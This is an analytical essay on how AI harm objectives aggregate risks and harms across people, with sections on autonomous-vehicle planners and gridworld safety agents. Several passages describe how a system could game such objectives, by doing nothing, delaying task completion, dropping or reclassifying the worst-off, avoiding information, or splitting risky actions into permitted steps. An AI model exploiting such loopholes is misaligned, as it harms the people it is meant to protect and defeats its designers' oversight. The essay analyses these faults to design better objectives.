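An AI system has incentives in the sense that training or planning favours whatever improves its score. With inaction as the baseline, doing nothing gets a perfect score of zero, as it did for the doctor who treats no one. Maximin and leximin would both reject an action that makes 999 people better off by 20 points each and one person worse off by 0.1.

Larger populations make this worse. If an action has an independent 1% chance of leaving each of 1,000 people slightly worse off, the chance that it harms no one is about 1 in 23,000. Smith and colleagues make a similar argument about a system with dozens of competing objectives. Almost any action scores badly on at least one of them, so they expect "no action" to win most of the time under a strict maximin or leximin rule.

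The sum rule is just as passive unless harm scores record gains as well as losses, because scores that stop at zero leave out the gains to the 999 people. A task reward can also outweigh a small harm, but not under a rule that compares harms first and uses reward only to break ties.

One of the gradual rules that Smith and colleagues tested turns a gain of *x* into ln(*x* + 1) and a loss of *x* into 1 − eˣ, then adds the results. The 999 gains of 20 add up to about 3,041 and the loss of 0.1 counts as about −0.1, so the system acts. It would refuse if the one person lost more than about 8 points. That limit depends on the units, and it falls to about 0.9 points if the designer records the same outcomes in tenths of a point.

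Another remedy for passivity is to change the baseline. If harm is the shortfall from a fixed standard of wellbeing, doing nothing leaves people's existing harms in the score, and the system can improve its score by reducing them. But the system is then also scored on harms it did not cause, and can improve its score by harming some people to rescue others. Keeling describes a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. An automated car can brake, in which case the motorcycle kills the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, which kills him and saves them. Keeling thinks braking is permissible. Both leximin and the sum rule, applied to final harms, favour ramming the motorcyclist. With a baseline of inaction they do not, so a designer who abandons that baseline to reduce passivity also loses some protection against this kind of intervention.

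### Putting off the penalty

An AI system may also be able to improve its score by delaying the end of its task. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) describe agents whose reward includes a term for other people's prospects, which the agent receives only when its task ends. Their example is a robot cook in a shared student kitchen, which should leave enough milk for whoever comes next. A robot that has used up the milk has a reason to keep cooking, and they warn that such agents may avoid finishing to delay or escape the penalty.

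Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of reward for each extra step and discounts the future by 1% per step. Delaying the final penalty by one step reduces its discounted value by 1%, so the agent does better by waiting whenever the penalty is above 100. The same is true at every later step, so the agent never finishes. Alamdari and colleagues note that under some conditions the best policy does finish, as it would here with a penalty below 100.

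A deadline that the agent can't move stops it from waiting forever. Penalizing harm as it happens also works, but it misses harm that appears only after the task ends, which the final term is meant to capture.

A baseline that moves creates a similar loophole. If harm is measured from a person's wellbeing just before each decision, the system can take 60 points from her one at a time and never record a harm above 1. If it is measured from what she has come to expect, the system can lower her expectations first. One of the versions Alamdari and colleagues describe compares people's prospects at the end with their prospects at the start. The agent is penalized for any fall below the starting level and gets no credit for a rise above it.

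Measuring harm against the starting state closes both loopholes, because the agent cannot change that state. But it also penalises the agent for changes it did not cause, which is a known fault. It lets the agent take back any benefit it has provided along the way, and anyone who arrives later has no starting level.

### Who counts

Maximin's score also improves if the worst-off person drops out of the count. Removing that person lowers the largest harm from 60 to 0 in option A, from 59 to 50 in B and from 40 to 10 in D, but leaves it at 60 in C. The sum rule has this problem too, since removing any harmed person lowers the total by her whole score. Maximin concentrates the incentive on the person who most needs protection, and the incentive is strongest when she is hard to help. In the earlier care example, 1,000 hours of care lowered the harm to the hardest-to-help patient from 80 to 60.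 Discharging her would lower the largest recorded harm to 50 and use no hours.

The most extreme way to remove her is to let her die, as in Hibbard's example. A deployed system can also use milder ways, such as closing her account, no longer asking how she is, or referring her to another service.

If the rule compares groups, the system can improve its score by reclassifying people. Suppose 10 people have a harm of 60 and 990 have a harm of 5. If they are scored as two groups, the worse-off group's average harm is 60. Merging them into one group lowers that figure to 5.55 without changing anyone's harm. Developers already make similar choices in ordinary training, where, as Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, the makeup of the rater pool determines how much weight each person's preferences get.

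A fixed list of people prevents most of this. The designer draws up the list before the system acts, and everyone on it keeps a harm score until the end, even if they stop using the service. Alamdari and colleagues' framework suits such a list because it can give each person a separate index and value function. But it also allows an index to stand for a subgroup, and an average within a subgroup can hide its worst-off member.

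Fixed lists leave out people born later and bystanders nobody foresaw. A rule that allows additions but no removals covers them, but it gives the system a reason to keep badly-off newcomers from joining, as a clinic might turn away the sickest applicants to protect its results. Someone other than the system therefore has to control both admission and removal.

Everyone on the list also needs a harm score after they die. If death scores 60 and a severe illness scores 80, the objective improves when a severely ill patient dies. Death must therefore score at least as high as any condition a person can survive. But then a single unavoidable death keeps the largest harm at that score, as in Hibbard's example. Counting only preventable deaths avoids this, provided the system being scored does not decide which deaths were preventable.

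Missing scores are harder to handle because the AI and the people affected have opposing incentives. If a person with no recent score counts as unharmed, the system gains by not asking her, but if she counts as severely harmed, she gains by not answering. Keeping her last known score means that neither gains from a missing score at first, but if her condition gets worse, the system gains by not updating it.

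## How should the rules treat a small risk spread over many people?

Most of the harm scores so far have described what would certainly happen to each person, but in use an AI system more often changes people's chances of harm. Suppose a health system must choose between saving one patient, Nora, who will otherwise certainly die, and removing a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of 5,000,000 other people. A death scores 100. If the system saves Nora, five of the others will die on average. If their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them dies is 1 − 0.999999^(5,000,000), or about 99.3%.

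Every aggregation rule has two versions here. The ex ante version calculates each person's expected harm and applies the rule to those expected harms. The ex post version applies the rule to the harms in each possible outcome, then averages the results, weighted by probability. In the table, lower scores are better, and each pair lists the score for saving Nora first and the score for protecting the others second.

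| Rule | Ex ante scores | Ex ante choice | Ex post scores | Ex post choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 500, 100 | Others | 500, 100 | Others |
| Sum of squares | 0.05, 10,000 | Nora | 50,000, 10,000 | Others |
| Maximin | 0.0001, 100 | Nora | 99.3, 100 | Nora, narrowly |
| Leximin (largest entry) | 0.0001, 100 | Nora | 99.3, 100 | Nora, narrowly |
| Average of the worst-off 1% | 0.0001, 0.002 | Nora | 0.01, 0.002 | Others |
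| Only harms above a floor of 10 | 0, 100 | Nora | 500, 100 | Others |
| Limited aggregation, *r* = 1/10 | 0, 100 | Nora | 500, 100 | Others |
| Cap of 50 | within, over | Nora | over in 99.3% of cases, always over | Needs a fallback |

Only the sum rule gives the same scores both ways, because the order of adding and averaging doesn't matter. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that a society can adopt both standpoints under risk, where the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty, where they are not.

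If the rule is applied ex ante, to each person's risk of death, even slight priority for the worse off is enough to save Nora. A power rule saves her once *p* exceeds about 1.12. If the same rule is applied ex post, to the resulting deaths, it protects the others at any *p*, because five deaths outweigh one.

Maximin saves Nora either way, but ex post the margin is under one point. If she had a 99% chance of dying instead of facing certain death, ex post maximin would abandon her, since 99 is less than 99.3. Leximin has no score to average, so the version in the table averages the largest harm, then the second largest, and so on. If a lottery were sure to kill exactly five of the others, the largest harms would tie and leximin would protect the crowd. (A driving planner discussed later ignores probability altogether and looks only at the worst harm that could occur, which here is a death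 under either choice.)

Ex post maximin also depends on whether people's risks are linked. Suppose the 5,000,000 people instead face a single event with a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths stay the same, but the expected largest harm falls from 99.3 to 0.0001. A system that minimises this figure would give up a great deal to replace a few scattered deaths with a tiny chance of killing everybody. A cap on the probability that anyone dies produces the same preference, which is alarming in a safety objective.

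### Judging people's prospects

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that prospects matter because tossing a coin to decide who suffers a harm is fairer than simply choosing someone. In the coin toss from Harsanyi's theorem, one of two people suffers a harm of 60. Choosing the person directly leads to the same final harms, so the ex post scores are equal, but ex ante maximin ranks the toss higher because it halves the largest expected harm. Once the coin has landed, though, one person's expected harm is 60 again, so a system that reapplies the ex ante rule would toss again unless it is committed to the first result.

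The philosopher Johann Frick offers a fuller defence, which Rüger (2018) describes and then criticises in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. In Frick's example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second gives every child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. The third fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 whose names are known.

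The first vaccine is best if the options are judged ex post by the strongest individual complaint, because each of the others leaves somebody dead. Frick prefers the second vaccine to the first, and the first to the third. He imagines choosing for one child at a time. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for that child and the first has a value of 8. The same is true for every other child, so the second vaccine can be justified to each of them as the best choice for her at the time. T. M. Scanlon had taken the ex post view but has since changed his position, and he credits Frick's work.

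Rüger replies that the ex ante view makes too much depend on what the chooser knows. In Rüger's example, a villain holds 26 hostages, each in a glass box, and one box is weaker than the rest. He will either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, disfiguring the people inside and leaving them at a wellbeing of 9.5 out of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, she stands to lose 10 and the others 0.5 each, so the ex ante view favours sparing her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected loss of 10/26, or 0.38, from a shot at the weak box and 0.48 from shots at the others. The ex ante view then favours shooting at the weak box, even though the person inside will die. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should make that difference.

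This can give an optimizer a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose a vaccine will fail for 1,000 unidentified children in a million, each failure causes 100 units of harm, and a free test would reveal who those children are. Without the test, each child's expected harm is 0.1. With it, the expected harm for each of the 1,000 rises to 100. Ex ante maximin therefore gives the system a reason to skip the test, unless it could help the children it identified. Frick defends going ahead without a test when testing would be very expensive, but the rule discourages even a free one.

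The more familiar objection is that the ex ante view lets one known person outweigh any number of unknown ones. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) describes a lottery that will kill 800 of 8 million New Yorkers, which someone can stop only by letting a Californian called Ted die. Each New Yorker's risk is one in ten thousand, so ex ante limited aggregation implies that we should save Ted. It also implies that we should save Ted's left hand rather than a trillion lives, if a lottery picked the trillion victims from a large enough population.

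Public health has a milder version of this conflict, Geoffrey Rose's "prevention paradox", in which saving the greater number competes with saving those most at risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that the ex ante view matches our intuitions in many such cases but may not match all of them.

Frick accepts that the ex ante view is only part of morality, and adds separate reasons to make people better off, which can favour the 800. Francis answers that these extra reasons must allow many deaths to outweigh one without allowing headaches to outweigh a death. A theory that did this would already be a full account of limited aggregation under risk, so the ex ante part would be redundant.

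Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, defends a preference for known victims on different grounds. In Zameska's example, an agent must either shoot at a person with a revolver that has one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The risk of a death is the same either way. Zameska would destroy the box, because actions have to be justifiable to actual people and the box may hold nobody. This reasoning gives Nora little advantage, because the 5,000,000 people at risk all certainly exist.

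### Judging what finally happens

Ex post rules can forbid almost everything. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried 2015) argues that principles that really avoid adding up harms would "rule out all action" if they covered ordinary risky conduct. Suppose a system must keep the chance that anyone dies below 1%. Francis cites a rate of roughly one fatal injury per ten million car trips in the United States. At that rate, a transport service would break the limit after about 100,000 trips. A health service would break it by giving 100 million children a vaccine with a one-in-a-million risk of death, even if the disease was serious enough that vaccination was in every child's interest.

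Francis finds the vaccine case persuasive but not decisive, since vaccination turns out to be against the interests of the children who die. Francis's main argument uses another lottery, in which 99 million people each hold a different one of 100 million tickets, and the holder of the drawn ticket dies. Someone can either stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from broken fingers. Ex post, a death is almost certain, so the broken fingers don't count. But if Bill were the only ticket holder, it would be fine to prevent the broken fingers, just as it is fine to drive someone with a broken finger to hospital at a tiny risk to pedestrians.

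Bill's own risk is the same in both cases. If his claim can exclude the claims of people whose fingers are at stake only when millions of others also face a risk like his, its force comes partly from those others' claims. Opponents of aggregation object to combining claims in this way.

Francis's solution distinguishes three senses of a claim's "strength": how much it adds to the total, how hard it is to disregard, and how far it can cause other claims to be disregarded. The amount it adds and its effect on other claims depend on the person's expected harm. How hard it is to disregard depends on the worst that could happen to her.

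In Nora's case, each of the 5,000,000 claims adds only 0.0001 to the total but is as hard to disregard as a claim against certain death. All of them therefore count, and their total of 500 outweighs the 100 on the other side. Suppose the choice is instead between removing those risks and preventing 5,000,000 headaches of 1 point each. A claim of 0.0001 is too weak to disqualify a headache, so the headaches count, and their total of 5,000,000 outweighs the 500 for removing the risks.

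Many people will dislike that last result. Francis defends it with the example of in-flight entertainment. A rough calculation from the industry's share of the world economy suggests that pollution from making these systems kills 100 to 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that production should stop. If the factories instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for stopping would seem much stronger. The two cases do seem different, but the reason could be that people easily overlook deaths they can't attach to anyone.

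### Priority weighting before and after

Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, test both versions of priority weighting on a parent's choice of where to live. Cathy has an even chance of developing a disability. In the city, her wellbeing would be 60 if she stayed healthy and 39 if she became disabled. In the suburbs, it would be 70 or 30. The suburbs give her the higher expected wellbeing, 50 against 49.5. Ex post priority weighting still favors the city, because the 9 points she would gain there if disabled count for more than the 10 she would gain in the suburbs if healthy. That choice is against the interests of Cathy, the only person affected.

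Ex ante weighting favors the suburbs for Cathy, but it makes a different mistake with two children, Frank and Gwyneth. Exactly one of them will become disabled, with equal chances for each. Each child's prospects are the same as Cathy's, so ex ante weighting again favors the suburbs. But the parent knows that in the suburbs one child will be at 30 instead of 39 so that the other can have 70 instead of 60. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the parent should choose the city here. Derek Parfit later proposed giving priority both to people with worse prospects and to people who end up worse off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve find this more plausible than either priority alone, though the combination can still override Cathy's interests.

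When choices come in sequence, the ex ante version can also fail to serve people's prospects. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people is more exposed to a danger. The system must then choose between a harm of 20 to each person, or 30 to the exposed person and 8 to the other. If it minimizes the sum of squared harms, it chooses 20 each, because 800 is less than 964. But before the toss, a plan of always taking the unequal option would have given each person an expected harm of only 19.

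### Norcross's cycle

Alastair Norcross uses a small risk spread over many people to challenge the belief that no number of headaches can outweigh a death. Beckers and colleagues restate his argument with three events that we seem to rank in a circle. One premature death seems worse than 5,000,000 moderate headaches. The headaches seem worse than 5,000,000 one-in-a-million risks of death, because people would take about that risk by driving to buy headache medication. Yet those risks seem worse than one death if they come from, say, poisonous gas in a city.

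A rule that gives each event one score must reject at least one of these claims. When a headache is scored at 1, the rules reject different claims.

| Rule | One death | 5,000,000 headaches | 5,000,000 risks | Worst to least bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 5,000,000 | 500 | Headaches, risks, death |
| Ex ante maximin | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 | Death, headaches, risks |
| Ex post maximin | 100 | 1 | 99.3 | Death, risks, headaches |
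| Ex post sum of fourth powers | 100 million | 5 million | 500 million | Risks, death, headaches |

Under Francis's proposal, the priorities form a circle. Preventing Nora's death comes before preventing the headaches, preventing the headaches comes before preventing the risks, and preventing the risks comes before preventing Nora's death. Francis replies to Norcross that identified and statistical deaths may differ morally.

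Beckers and colleagues deny that there is a circle. They multiply each harm by a weight that reflects how people react to its probability, instead of by the probability. People treat the risk of death from driving as practically zero because driving is familiar, but they treat an equal risk from the gas as larger than it is because the gas is new and frightening. The headaches are therefore worse than the driving risks, and the gas risks are worse than one death, but the two sets of risks are no longer the same event.

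This removes the circle but doesn't guarantee its first step. Suppose a headache scores 0.00001, so that 5,000,000 of them come to 50 and one death is worse. Just over 10 million headaches would then outweigh the death, whatever weights apply to risks. Beckers and colleagues also suggest treating the person who dies as a group of one, so that their penalty for singling out a group would apply. A penalty of 100,000 raises the number of headaches needed to about 10 billion, which is still finite.

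### Should an objective copy people's reactions to risk?

*On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) uses probability weights to explain why people prefer some ways of spreading a fixed amount of harm. It assumes that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. One standard curve, from the economist Drazen Prelec, turns a probability *p* into e^(−(−ln *p*)^*a*). Suppose *a* is 0.65 and the expected harm is always one victim. Then one certain victim counts as 1, two people with a half chance each count as 0.91 together, and 100 people with a 1% chance each count as 6.7 together.

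Heidari and colleagues prove that, for one unit of harm, the total perceived harm is lowest when two people share nearly all the risk equally. They link this preference for partly concentrated risk to the US military draft, which replaced years of uncertainty for every eligible man with priority groups based on age. They stress that they are interpreting such policies, not recommending a way to allocate risk.

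That caution is wise, because the same weights would distort a safety objective. On Prelec's curve, a one-in-a-million risk counts as about 4 in 1,000, so a risk to 5,000,000 people would count as about 20,000 deaths instead of the expected 5. The system would let thousands of identified people die to prevent that risk. If it treated the risk as zero, it would accept the five expected deaths to prevent one headache.

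Both overweighting and underweighting small risks cause deaths in practice. Beckers and colleagues report that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which led to a significant increase in deaths. Their example of underweighting is a driverless car with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. Giving such risks no weight matches most people's preference for the faster car, but it ignores the expected 2.5 extra deaths over 5,000,000 trips.

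The formula also has a technical weakness. It weights each possible situation separately, so the result depends on how finely the designer divides them. If a one-in-two-million chance has a weight of zero, so does a 10% risk of death made up of 200,000 distinct possible accidents, each that unlikely.

People's worry still matters, but it can be scored as a separate harm. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes comparing both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. If each of the 5,000,000 people suffers 0.001 points of worry, that adds 5,000 points, ten times the harm expected from the deaths. Scoring worry separately keeps the estimated risk of death accurate, but it gives the system a new incentive to hide the danger.

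### A negligible risk, repeated

A deployed system may apply the same policy millions of times. Suppose each use exposes a different person to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death.

| Uses | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

Ex ante maximin gives every row the same score, 0.0001, because nobody's individual risk changes. The ex post maximin score rises with the number of uses at first, then levels off. Going from 5 million uses to 10 million adds only 0.7 points, although five more people are expected to die. If each use earns 0.00005 units of task reward, the sum rule never allows the policy, because each use adds 0.0001 in expected harm. Ex ante maximin allows it from the third use, and ex post maximin allows it only above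 about 1.6 million uses.

*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also cannot adequately explain why people killed by an activity should receive compensation, even when the activity was permissible.

Small risks add up for people who face them repeatedly. Someone who faces a one-in-a-million risk of death every day for 30 years has about a 1.1% chance of dying from it. Among 5,000,000 such people, about 54,000 would die. A system that scores each day separately would never record an expected harm above 0.0001 for anyone. It could also get around a limit on risk per decision by splitting a forbidden action with a one-in-1,000 risk into 1,000 permitted steps with a one-in-a-million risk each.

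A running total of each person's risk closes that loophole, but it misses policies that expose someone new each time. Catching those requires a limit on total expected deaths across everyone the system affects. Like the sum rule, this limit adds up small risks to different people, even if the rest of the objective gives priority to the worst off.

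## What did driving planners and simulated agents with such objectives do?

Leben's collision algorithm deals only with imminent crashes. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that weighs the risks to everyone nearby throughout ordinary driving. Its objective combines an average, a penalty for inequality, a form of maximin and a cap, so it shows how several of the rules behave together.

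### The Munich planner

The planner, developed at the Technical University of Munich, generates many paths for the car and estimates the risk each path creates for each road user. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It then picks the path that minimizes its objective function from the best level that contains any paths, follows that path for one time step and plans again.

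A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users are likely to go. The harm is

*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*ₐ)),

where Δ*v* is the person's change of speed in the crash, *c*ₐ depends on where the impact falls, and the constants come from US crash records. The scale follows the chance of a serious injury. It ignores age and sex but uses the masses of the two parties. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes 94% of the combined change of speed and the car 6%. Pedestrians and cyclists also have their own harm curve, because nothing shields them.

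The planner rejects a path that exceeds the risk cap if a valid alternative exists. For example, the car stays behind a group of cyclists if overtaking would be too risky. If no path is valid, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and minimises the risk cost alone. Geisslinger and colleagues don't give the cap a value, because they think society should agree on one.

The risk cost itself, in Geisslinger and colleagues' notation, is

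*J* = *w*_B *J*_B + *w*_E *J*_E + *w*_M *J*_M − *w*_B *J*_R,

where each *w* is a weight and the four terms are:

- *J*_B, the average risk to all road users;
- *J*_E, the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs;
- *J*_M, the largest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power *γ* of at least 1;
- *J*_R, the sum of everyone's risks, each multiplied by that person's share of responsibility for the danger, which is at least 0 and below 1.

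The first three terms can score the four options for 1,000 people if we treat every harm as certain and divide it by 100 to fit the planner's scale. With equal weights and *γ* = 1, the costs are:

| Option | Average | Inequality | Largest harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0006 | 0.0012 | 0.60 | 0.602 |
| B | 0.5001 | 0.0002 | 0.59 | 1.090 |
| C | 0.6000 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.200 |
| D | 0.1003 | 0.0006 | 0.40 | 0.501 |

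The order is D, A, B, C, the same as under justifiability to each person. The inequality term hardly matters here, so the rule is close to an even mix of largest and average harm. But harms below 1 shrink as the exponent *γ* rises, and A overtakes D once *γ* passes about 4.1. Geisslinger and colleagues introduce *γ* as a discount because the largest-harm term leaves out probabilities, which are usually low. It also determines how much one victim counts against 999 others.

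Leaving out probability can lead to strange choices. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a 1 in 10 chance of a harm of 0.3, and another gives her a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harm of 0.8. Her risk is 3,750 times as high on the first path. If the car's own risk is negligible and both paths are within the cap, the planner still takes the first path unless *γ* is above about 14, because the largest possible harm is smaller on that path.

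The inequality term has a different fault, which is that with equal weights on the two terms, the objective can reward endangering someone who was safe, even though nobody gains. Suppose three of four road users each have a risk of 0.1 and the fourth has none. The average is 0.075 and the average difference is 0.05, for a total of 0.125. Raising the fourth person's risk to 0.1 brings the average to 0.1 and the difference to 0, so the total falls to 0.1. Parfit aimed his argument for priority over equality at this kind of result.

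The responsibility term is meant to discourage people from exploiting the car, for instance by stepping in front of it because they know it will stop. It gives less weight to people who break traffic rules, and slightly less to every motor vehicle because of the danger its mass creates. Geisslinger and colleagues weight this term the same as the average so that the planner never tries to raise a responsible person's risk without benefit.

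The printed formula doesn't guarantee that. It divides *J*_B by the number of road users, but not *J*_R. With five road users, a person's risk has a weight of 0.2 in *J*_B and, if her responsibility is 0.5, a weight of 0.5 in *J*_R. The net weight is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the combined value of these two terms improves as her risk rises. With 50 road users, any responsibility above 0.02 would have this effect. Dividing *J*_R by the number of road users as well would fix this.

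Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were built by hand to be dangerous. The researchers gave all the principles equal weight and compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated traffic did not react to the car, so the test did not evaluate that term.

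Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison focused on the 100 highest. Pedestrians and cyclists faced much lower risks under the ethical planner than under the selfish one. The car's own risk was similar under both, and any increase was smaller than the reduction for pedestrians and cyclists. They still faced higher risks than other road users, because a crash does them more harm.

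The result was weaker for the accidents that happened in the simulation, where total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but errors in the risk model would be a problem for the planner because it relies on that model for every decision.

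None of the three planners minimised average risk alone, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of maximin. Simply counting the risk to pedestrians and cyclists could account for the whole shift of risk away from them.

### From planning to learning, and back to a sum

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich cost to train a driving agent. The agent learns by trial and error to drive smoothly and make progress while keeping its accumulated risk cost below a limit. The cost has the same average, inequality and largest-harm terms, and again omits the responsibility term. A selfish version counts only the risk to the car.

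Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the risk cost is usually near zero and gives the agent little to learn from. Li and Okhrin therefore had the agent revisit the experiences that its current estimates predicted least accurately, shifting the emphasis between reward and cost during training. They trained it on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo's cars and tested it on 75 others. The table compares its average modelled risks with those of a standard agent that had no risk cost.

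| Training objective | Cost limit | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.044 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The ethical agent put others at less risk than the selfish one at all three limits, and at two of them it was also safer for the car. Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving protects the driver too, which makes sense because avoiding a crash usually helps both parties. For the same reason, the selfish agent achieved 78% to 93% of the ethical agent's reduction in risk to others.

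The remaining difference is harder to interpret because the scores varied widely between scenarios. At the strictest limit, the ethical agent's risk to others was 0.071 with a standard deviation of 0.074. Unless the weights compensate, the same limit may also be stricter for the ethical agent, whose cost has three terms instead of one.

The benefit also depended on the training method. Li and Okhrin tested two reduced versions of their agent, one without selective replay of experiences and one without a memory of recent events. In five of six comparisons, the ethical version of these agents put others at more risk than the selfish version. For the agent without memory at the strictest limit, the risk to others was 0.213 for the ethical version and 0.158 for the selfish one. An objective meant to protect other people may fail to do so if the system can't learn from the rare events in which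 they get hurt.

The results in individual scenarios are encouraging. On a narrow two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, the standard agent and the two reduced agents tried to overtake a cyclist, while the full ethical agent stayed behind. In an unprotected left turn, all the agents gave way to the other car, but the standard agent came within 0.4 seconds of a collision, and the full ethical agent kept the risk lowest.

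Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. If the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, the planner may rate the manoeuvre as safe because it has the car's exact planned path. The other driver doesn't know that path and may see a serious risk.

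Tolksdorf and colleagues are right about this difference in knowledge. They also write that the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly a crash would hurt each party, but the planner's harm formula accounts for both mass and protection. They mention a published debate in which critics argued that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that its principles can conflict. The example of the four road users shows such a conflict between the inequality term and the average.

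Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner estimates each collision risk twice, once from the car's perspective and once from the other road user's. An egoistic version minimises the first estimate, an altruistic version minimises the second, and a collective version minimises the average of the two. All three also take travel efficiency into account. The researchers ran them in 683 scenarios at T-junctions, at merging points and on a highway. They repeated the altruistic and collective runs with low, moderate and high uncertainty about what the car would do next.

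Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version lowered the risk to other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The car merged into a narrow gap when others could predict it well, but otherwise slowed down and waited for a larger gap. At a T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let that vehicle pass first.

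The altruistic version had the highest total risk of the three. Compared with the collective version, it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer. The problem is again ignored harm, this time to the car's own occupants. The planner accepts any increase in their risk that lowers other people's risk by even a fraction of a point, as long as the car can still make progress.

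The collective version is a sum that counts both sides of each possible collision, with no maximin term, inequality penalty or cap. Its results therefore show how much a planner can do for others without giving anyone priority. They don't show what would happen to a road user whose high risk the sum would accept for everyone else's benefit. The study is also limited because the other vehicles did not react to the car. The researchers also chose the levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of how other drivers predict an automated car are still at an early stage.

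### Soft maximin in gridworlds

In 2021, Smith and colleagues tested gradual alternatives to maximin in small simulated grid worlds. Their agents balanced two rewards, one for performing a task and one for avoiding side effects. Because the agents did not balance harms to different people, the experiment is more relevant to combining a task with a safety objective than to protecting the worst-off person in a group.

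Each agent passed both rewards through a curve and added the results. Smith and colleagues compared four curves, where *x* is a reward and may be negative:

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Split | ln(*x* + 1) above zero, 1 − e^(−*x*) at or below zero |
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−*x*) |
| Linear-exponential | 1 − e^(−*x*) + *x* |
| Squared error | *x* for the task, −*x*² for safety violations |

All four penalize large losses heavily but differ greatly in the weight they give to gains. Raising the reward from 10 to 20 adds 10 under the linear-exponential curve, about 0.65 under the split curve and less than 0.0001 under the exponential curve. An agent with the exponential curve therefore has almost no reason to improve on a reward that is already good.

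They compared these agents with the best-performing rule from earlier work by the computer scientist Peter Vamplew and colleagues. That rule first raises the safety reward to a threshold and then maximises the task reward.

In two of the four worlds, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one. It can pick up a dropped bottle in one of these worlds, but the bottle breaks in the other. The third world is based on the puzzle game *Sokoban*. The agent must push a box out of its way, and the quicker push leaves the box stuck in a corner. In the last world, the agent can go around a corridor in 10 moves or through two doors in 6. Leaving a door open carries a penalty of 10, so the best solution is to close the doors on the way through, which takes 8 moves.

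A safety rule should work whatever units the rewards are recorded in, so Smith and colleagues ran each world nine times, once with the original rewards and eight times with either the task reward or the safety reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. They scored the agents on a fixed combination of task and safety, in which one unit of safety was worth 10 to 50 units of task performance.

After 5,000 rounds of training, the split curve and the threshold rule performed almost equally well. They differed mainly in how many mistakes the agents made while learning, and those mistakes matter if a system learns in the real world. The table gives average scores during training for two of the worlds (higher is better).

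| World and rewards | Split | Exponential | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles, original | 5.57 | 4.61 | 2.55 |
| Breakable bottles, task × 100 | 5.38 | −16.27 | 2.04 |
| Breakable bottles, safety × 100 | −4.33 | 4.00 | −0.21 |
| Sokoban, original | 11.06 | 10.55 | 10.91 |
| Sokoban, task × 100 | 10.86 | −1.71 | 9.90 |
| Sokoban, safety × 100 | 2.97 | 8.97 | 10.67 |

Larger task rewards ruined the exponential curve's performance, but the split curve still did well. The split curve did much worse when the safety reward was 100 times as large. It scored higher than the threshold rule in 23 of the 36 combinations of world and scale, though often by very little. Smith and colleagues conclude that no agent was clearly the best overall, but the split curve did well in the widest range of settings.

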